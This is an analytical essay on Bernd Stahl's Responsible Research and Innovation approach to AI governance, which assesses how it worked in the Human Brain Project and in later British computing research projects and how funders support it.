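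Companies have adopted the language of responsibility without encouragement from funders. According to BRAID's *Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a study from a British research programme, the label "Responsible AI" emerged in 2017 as a "reassuring-sounding banner". AI companies and large consultancies used it for research on making products meet social expectations such as fairness, privacy and safety. This work is useful, but making a product fairer is a much narrower task than asking whether anyone should build it.

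Stahl's own answer is the responsible AI ecosystem. Business scholars have used the ecosystem metaphor since the 1990s for groups of companies, universities, public bodies and others that compete and cooperate around a technology. In his 2022 article, Stahl argues that this literature neglects ethics. He searched the database Scopus for "innovation ecosystem" and got 1,258 results, but only nine when he added "ethic". He accepts that this does not prove the point, since authors can discuss ethical issues in other words. He proposes to fill the gap with RRI, defining a responsible ecosystem as one that helps its members carry out the four AREA activities.

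Meta-responsibility has the advantage of covering relationships outside any single project. In his 2023 article, Stahl illustrates this with software that detects financial fraud. The developer may be in the best position to notice that the software disadvantages people of a certain race or gender. The employer has to comply with data protection law and relies on the developer's work to meet a financial regulator's requirements. These duties depend on each other. A developer can do little about bias if the employer allows no time for it, and the employer may not allow the time unless the regulator asks about bias. Stahl therefore extends meta-responsibility from research to whole AI ecosystems.

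He sets three requirements for this:

- The ecosystem needs clear boundaries. People have to specify which technology, region and area of use they mean, because "AI" covers too many things for one set of rules. National borders alone won't do, since the technology and many of the companies are global.
- Its members need shared knowledge. This includes technical expertise, but also an understanding of ethics and human rights and of how to run a consultation. Impact assessments and technical standards are two ways of building up this knowledge and passing it on.
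- Its governance must be adaptable, so that laws, regulators and company rules can change as the technology does.

Stahl says a small company could, under this scheme, assess the impact of its AI, train its staff, help write industry standards and appoint an AI ethics officer. He notes that an ethics officer may lead colleagues to think ethics is no longer their concern. All these steps are feasible, but they suit a company that already wants to take them.

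Stahl acknowledges that some scholars doubt the ecosystem metaphor is the best way to understand innovation. Describing how an ecosystem evolves also does not establish how it *ought* to evolve, and talk of natural selection can make the winners of competition look as if they deserved to win. Nobody is in charge of a forest, but a small number of identifiable people decide when a company releases a powerful AI system, and treating everything as interdependent makes it easier for them to avoid blame. Stahl also says that his 2022 article is conceptual and provides no empirical evidence that thinking in this way would be productive.

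### What if a company refuses?

Neither article says who must act when a company refuses to cooperate. The 2022 article assumes that ecosystems want to behave responsibly and discusses what this would involve. Stahl sketches two reasons they might want to. Meeting society's preferences may help an ecosystem survive in the long term, and people ought to take moral account of each other anyway. A company that expects to dominate a market by moving first could find the first reason unconvincing and ignore the second.

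In the 2023 article, Stahl argues that an ecosystem cannot be responsible in the way a person can, because it lacks qualities such as awareness and rationality. He calls an ecosystem responsible if it establishes who is answerable for the consequences of its systems. He leaves open whether somebody should also answer for the ecosystem as a whole. In the fraud example, everyone might know that the employer is answerable for biased software, but the employer could still decline to fix it.

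In the book, Stahl goes further and insists that a recommendation can succeed only if it is clear who will implement it. For governments, he proposes an organisation that supports existing regulators and makes sure that somebody holds each responsibility. For companies, he suggests a digital officer modelled on the data protection officer, whom the company pays but whose duties come from data protection rules rather than the company's needs. Data protection officers have some independence because European law requires it and because regulators can fine companies that break the rules. If digital officers had no similar backing, a company could overrule its officer or abolish the post.

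Stahl counts legislation as part of an ecosystem's governance, and he names the EU's AI regulation, then still a proposal, as the most relevant example for Europeans. His answer to the objection therefore does not rely on goodwill alone. But the power to compel a company comes from the law. RRI helps legislators decide what to require and helps willing companies go beyond those requirements. This is useful, but it offers little protection against a company that refuses to cooperate in a country whose government cannot or will not force it to.

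## What happened when the approach was tried

The largest trial of Stahl's approach was the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and built digital tools for brain research and brain-inspired computing. It had a budget of about €450 million and more than 100 partner organisations, and Stahl and colleagues (2021) knew of no project that had invested more in RRI. Von Schomberg puts the grant much higher, at slightly over €1 billion. In a catalogue of its publications on ethics, the Human Brain Project (2023) says the social sciences and humanities received about 5% of the budget, or a little over €20 million on the lower figure.

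Neuroscientists and philosophers jointly proposed this work at a planning meeting in Paris in 2011, according to the Human Brain Project's *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), an anthology by the team and some outside scholars. In July 2014, several hundred scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission asking for changes to the project's management and scientific focus. RRI is supposed to raise questions about purpose, but here scientists raised them through a public protest. The ethics team had been at work for less than a year, so it would be unfair to blame them. But a team employed by a project may always find it hard to ask whether the project is a good idea.

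### The four activities in practice

The Foresight Lab at King's College London handled anticipation until 2020. Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, describe how they studied the views of scientists and other interested groups, and wrote short stories set in the near future to start discussions. They also held workshops on dual use, which traditionally means civilian research that armies can use as well. They invited the scientists and engineers whose work seemed most open to misuse, and wrote scenarios with them on topics such as the security risks of open-access supercomputers. They concluded that the line between civilian and military was too crude, because political, security and intelligence uses can also do harm.

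This led to a lasting change, as the project's directors set up a Dual Use Working Group that met every two months and gave researchers somewhere to raise concerns. The lab's workshops on brain modelling also unexpectedly started a conversation with The Virtual Brain, a simulation platform that later joined the project and became a key part of it. Even so, Aicardi and colleagues write that they raised awareness among "some" researchers, and that foresight still needs mechanisms to influence the direction of research.

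For reflection, philosophers worked with neuroscientists on the concepts behind the research. One question was what criteria people should use to decide whether an animal or an AI system is conscious, and how the answer should affect data collection and sharing. The team still listed the question as open in 2021.

The Danish Board of Technology, a foundation that organises public consultations, ran most of the engagement work. In the first seven years the team held three major rounds across Europe with more than 3,300 citizens. A further round in 2021 and 2022 involved over 450 citizens and 25 experts in six countries. It dealt with disease signatures, which are patterns in medical data that could identify a brain disorder. At the workshops, citizens formed their views in the morning, before meeting the experts, so that the experts would not sway them.

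The citizens asked for an independent European board to oversee the collection and sharing of data. They also wanted more research on prevention and more money for overlooked diseases. The organisers replied in the anthology that such a board might be a solution and that there were other options, including the data rules the project already had. The project was entering its last year and could do very little about funding priorities.

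Much of the work under action was ethics support for the scientists. Each subproject had an ethics rapporteur, usually one of its own scientists, who kept a one-page summary of the ethical issues its research raised. Rapporteurs and managers also met the ethics support team every year. The advisory board helped establish the post of ombudsperson and a system for registering concerns.

Two results of this work are easier to check than the rest. The Commission's reviewers found the project's early ethics management unsatisfactory, but in May 2022 they gave it the top rating of "excellent" for the first time. This was a judgement by outsiders, though largely about whether the project could document its compliance. Women's share of scientific leadership positions also rose, from 16% in September 2017 to 36% in January 2022. The project reorganised itself in 2020, so it is hard to say how much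 of the rise came from the equality team's mentoring, guidelines and targets.

### What the project did about AI

*Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project* (Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues, 2018), which Stahl co-wrote with four others, discusses how to manage the existential risk from general AI and the nearer dangers of specialised AI. It appeared in a special issue of *Futures* on catastrophic and existential risks. The Human Brain Project might itself contribute significantly to AI, and the article uses machine intelligence as a case to show how the project combined foresight, efforts to raise researchers' awareness and ethics management.

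The article treats existential risk as something a research organisation can try to manage. This fits RRI better than Stahl's decision, in his book three years later, to set superintelligence aside as a non-urgent metaphysical issue. However, the article does not seem to have influenced the project's research much. When members of the Foresight Lab looked back in 2023, they did not discuss existential risk. Their section on AI concerns trust between the clinicians who use medical AI and the researchers who develop it. They found that trust was stronger where developers were open about their data and the logic of their algorithms, and where developers drew on clinicians' experience of patients from early on.

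The Human Brain Project's main statement on the subject was its *Opinion on Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. The team began it in 2019 and published it in 2021, after webinars, consultations and workshops. It covers problems such as misuse, premature applications and threats to democratic freedoms, and makes six recommendations to the project. The last three set out a research agenda on what happens when companies commercialise the project's AI or researchers transfer it to other countries.

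In March 2019 the project had also brought experts together in Copenhagen to discuss what good AI would require, according to DataEthics' *AI recommendations from the Human Brain Project*. Their proposals, which the Danish Board of Technology's *AI 360* also lists, included a quality mark for trustworthy companies, an AI ombudsperson and an agency to check labels on AI products. Most of these were for governments to carry out, so the neuroscience project could only pass them on.

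The Opinion on AI was the last of three. The team wanted an action plan to follow each one, but the catalogue of publications lists a plan only for the first.

| Opinion | Published | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy | 2017 | An action plan |
| Responsible dual use | 2018 | The Dual Use Working Group |
| Trust and transparency in AI | 2021 | Interviews, a survey of the project's AI researchers, a workshop and further recommendations |

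The workshop on AI took place in November 2022, less than a year before the funding ended, so the Opinion led mostly to more study and advice. The team does not report that the project changed, delayed or abandoned any AI system as a result. This may be partly because much of the research was far from practical use, but the dual-use work faced the same difficulty and still produced a standing group.

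Some scientists also resisted the Opinions, questioning whether the RRI team had any mandate to make recommendations to the project and whether the documents should be public. On dual use and AI, scientists on the governing bodies responded more constructively and proposed working on the issues jointly. They had the authority to set up a group on dual use, which probably explains why that Opinion had more effect than the workshops alone could have had.

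### What the team learned

In their 2021 article, Stahl and 15 co-authors from the RRI team reflect on eight years of this work. Their most important lesson is that legal compliance tends to dominate. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force, researchers across the project paid attention, and the project could find resources for a data protection officer. It was much harder to create the same urgency about open questions, such as the potential impact of creating artificial consciousness.

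The team takes compliance seriously because laws often express what a society has decided it wants, but it worries that people stop there. On dual use, for example, compliance meant checking export restrictions, which hardly mattered for basic research. If the team had checked only those, it would have missed nearly everything it later found worth discussing.

A second lesson concerns public engagement, which Stahl and colleagues say informed the Opinions and the project's later plans. But they also say that particular recommendations were hard to follow as they passed through partners and working groups. This is a serious gap, given that 3,300 people took part. A citizen who spent a day discussing data protection could not easily have found out whether it made any difference. The project counted its published papers, workshops and reviewed ethics approvals, but the team admits that the value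 of these figures is hard to assess.

They also acknowledge that funders and scientists usually bring in RRI after making the main decisions, when it can only legitimise a project or make minor changes to it. Researchers in the Human Brain Project often saw RRI as an external imposition. Some also regarded excessive bureaucracy as an ethical concern. The RRI literature hardly discusses this problem, and an ethics team that gives researchers more forms to fill in could easily make it worse.

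Three former members of the project's ethics advisory bodies reached similar conclusions in the Human Brain Project's anthology. They started in 2014 with a vague mandate and spent their first period working out their role. As a small group of volunteers, they never had a full view of the personal data the project's teams were collecting. They helped to create channels for raising concerns, but found no effective way to deal with the optimism in large projects about what the research will achieve, or with the feeling that such a project is too big to fail. They add that ethics work can be oversold in the same way.

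Nearly all of this evidence comes from people assessing their own work. The 2021 article says that its lessons do not "fit a neat methodology description" and came from internal reflection and debate. Self-assessment makes the reported successes hard to verify, but it is a reason to take the reported failures more seriously, since the team had little to gain by exaggerating them. The team also had no comparison group. According to the anthology, other countries' large brain initiatives mostly treated ethics as a regulatory matter. They would have been a natural comparison, but the team did not use them to test whether the extra work led to different research.

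RRI struggled to influence priorities in the Human Brain Project, and it would probably struggle more in a commercial AI laboratory unless the company's leaders wanted it or a regulator insisted. The project had public money, a funder that reviewed its ethics, and a rule against military work. Its RRI team could publish recommendations that some of the project's scientists disliked. A commercial laboratory may have none of these, and it may also be racing to release a product.

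### Responsibility by design

The team also worried about what would happen after the project's funding ended. The project's main legacy is EBRAINS, a shared European infrastructure that gives researchers data, software and computing for work on the brain. Researchers would still be using it long after the RRI team had gone. Stahl and colleagues therefore proposed "responsibility by design", meaning that RRI should be built into what a project leaves behind.

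Consultants had already used the phrase in an early evaluation of RRI in 2012. The team gave it two meanings. The practical one is to make responsible conduct part of the infrastructure's rules, technology and community. The more ambitious one is to bring anticipation, reflection and engagement into the decision whether to launch a project. The second would answer the complaint that RRI arrives too late, but a team inside an existing project cannot achieve it because it depends on funders and governments.

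Data governance is the clearest example of what the approach meant in practice. At EBRAINS, committees review access to data, procedures set out how to handle it, and technical measures such as encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) protect it. Researchers who want human data have to deal with these safeguards even if no one from the RRI team is there to explain them.

The broader parts of RRI are harder to build in. A task force wrote an ethics and society vision, which the EBRAINS board adopted, and helped draft the outlines of an Ethics and Society Committee. The team also produced 17 training modules. Six months before the training was due to end, attendance was already 70% above the target of 150. Over 90% of the feedback was positive, though only about half of the participants gave any. George Ogoh, who describes the programme in the anthology, doubted that future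 users would find or use the materials unless somebody directed or compelled them to. He also warned that compulsion could look like "ethics policing".

In 2021 the team predicted that legal requirements would be easier to carry over into EBRAINS than foresight or public engagement. They also noticed that the effects of their proposal would appear only after the funding for RRI had ended, when nobody would be left to measure them.

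Von Schomberg, writing in the anthology as an outsider, thought the project had made its research more responsible but had not properly dealt with innovation. Companies could use its open data to develop brain-stimulation devices but keep the algorithms secret, so regulators could not check what the devices do. He proposed a code of conduct for companies that use the data, with RRI as part of the licensing arrangements. This would extend responsibility by design to businesses, and the licence would be enforceable. The project's own team had planned to develop a method for companies to identify ethical issues, which is a weaker tool because companies could choose not to use it.

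### Between the project and the university

After the Human Brain Project, Stahl studied RRI on a smaller scale in British computing research. In their 2024 article, Stahl and colleagues asked what helps and hinders RRI at different levels of an organisation. They interviewed 14 people, most of them researchers, between July and September 2021, and worked with two year-long projects. Members of both projects completed ORBIT's online self-assessment and attended a workshop with Moral-IT cards, a deck that prompts discussion of a technology's ethical issues. Two workshops were planned for each project, but there was only time for one.

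The first project developed a way to learn what consumers want from everyday products such as packaged food. Its members found the exercises very time-consuming but later thought they had been worth the time, partly because they helped with the application for ethics approval. But the two studies ran at the same time, and there was too little time left to draw up and carry out an RRI plan.

The second project used AI to detect harmful messages, such as those about bullying or self-harm, in the forums of an online counselling company for young people. The discussions raised the question of how to obtain consent for using anonymous posts by children under 13. The team and the company then changed the scope of the data so that they needed none from that age group.

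This is the most concrete change in either study, and it removed a real problem. It may also have had a drawback that the article does not discuss. If children under 13 write differently from teenagers, a system trained without their posts could be worse at detecting when they are in danger. The change arose from a question about consent, which an ordinary ethics review or a data protection officer might also have raised.

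Otherwise, Stahl and colleagues say, their work stayed mostly theoretical and had little immediate impact on the two projects. That is disappointing given the favourable conditions. Both teams had volunteered, both were funded by programmes that required a section on RRI in every proposal, and several of the researchers being studied co-wrote the article.

The authors concluded that RRI should sit at what they call the meso-level, in structures between a single project and a university, such as a research programme that funds many projects over several years. A single project is too short to build up expertise, and a university's policies are too general to guide a computer scientist's work. A programme can pay for training, keep up relationships with companies and patient groups, and explain what a funder's requirements mean in a particular field.

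This is a sensible answer to the lack of time and unclear expectations that interviewees complained about. It also matches what happened in the Human Brain Project, where the dual-use group outlasted individual workshops. But every project in the study already belonged to a programme of this kind, so there were no projects outside one to compare them with. Even with the support those programmes gave, the exercises had little effect.

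### From compliance back to ethics

In *Rethinking ethics and compliance in interdisciplinary and big data-driven neuroscience projects*, Stahl, Ogoh and Walter argue that research ethics works well when people agree on what is wrong and how to prevent it, as with experiments on people who have not consented, but badly when a question is new or has no agreed answer.

One of their examples is the brain scan. Researchers used to assume that removing the name and facial features made a scan anonymous, so they could share it freely. Later work showed that people can be identified even from such scans, which may therefore legally count as personal data. A researcher who followed the old procedure would have complied with the rules and still exposed the participants. Two principles also conflict here, because open data makes science easier to check, but protecting the participants may require keeping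 the data closed. The authors say that AI raises similar questions, since hidden bias in a model can affect how scientists interpret their results.

They want scientists to make philosophical inquiry part of their research. To encourage this, universities could consider it in promotions, and projects could involve patients, set up boards of interested groups and add ethics to their required reports. Their article is a short comment and does not test any of these measures. Reporting requirements could easily become another form of compliance, although boards and patients are harder to satisfy with paperwork because they can object.

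### Where funders stand

Much of this depends on funding. Stahl and colleagues report in their 2024 article that the Commission's weaker emphasis on RRI in Horizon Europe has also meant fewer funding opportunities for it. Some funding remains, and Stahl, Ogoh and Walter did their work on ethics and responsible innovation in an EU-funded project. Horizon Europe's ethics self-assessment also includes the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, but a self-assessment list is closer to compliance than to the open discussion that the Human Brain Project's team wanted.

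British support had held up better by 2024, though it seemed to vary between research councils. The best example in AI is Responsible AI UK, which UKRI is funding from 2023 to 2028. The programme employs a lead and a coordinator for responsible innovation, offers workshops and a toolkit, and asks every project it funds to name someone responsible for this work. Some of this drew on lessons from the 2024 study, so the programme is a chance to see whether support at that level achieves more than the two case projects did.

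It is less clear how funders' policies have changed since then. ORBIT's training for doctoral centres was still running in 2026, which suggests that British funders are still interested. But their requirements are grant conditions, so a council could relax them as the Commission did, without a change in the law.
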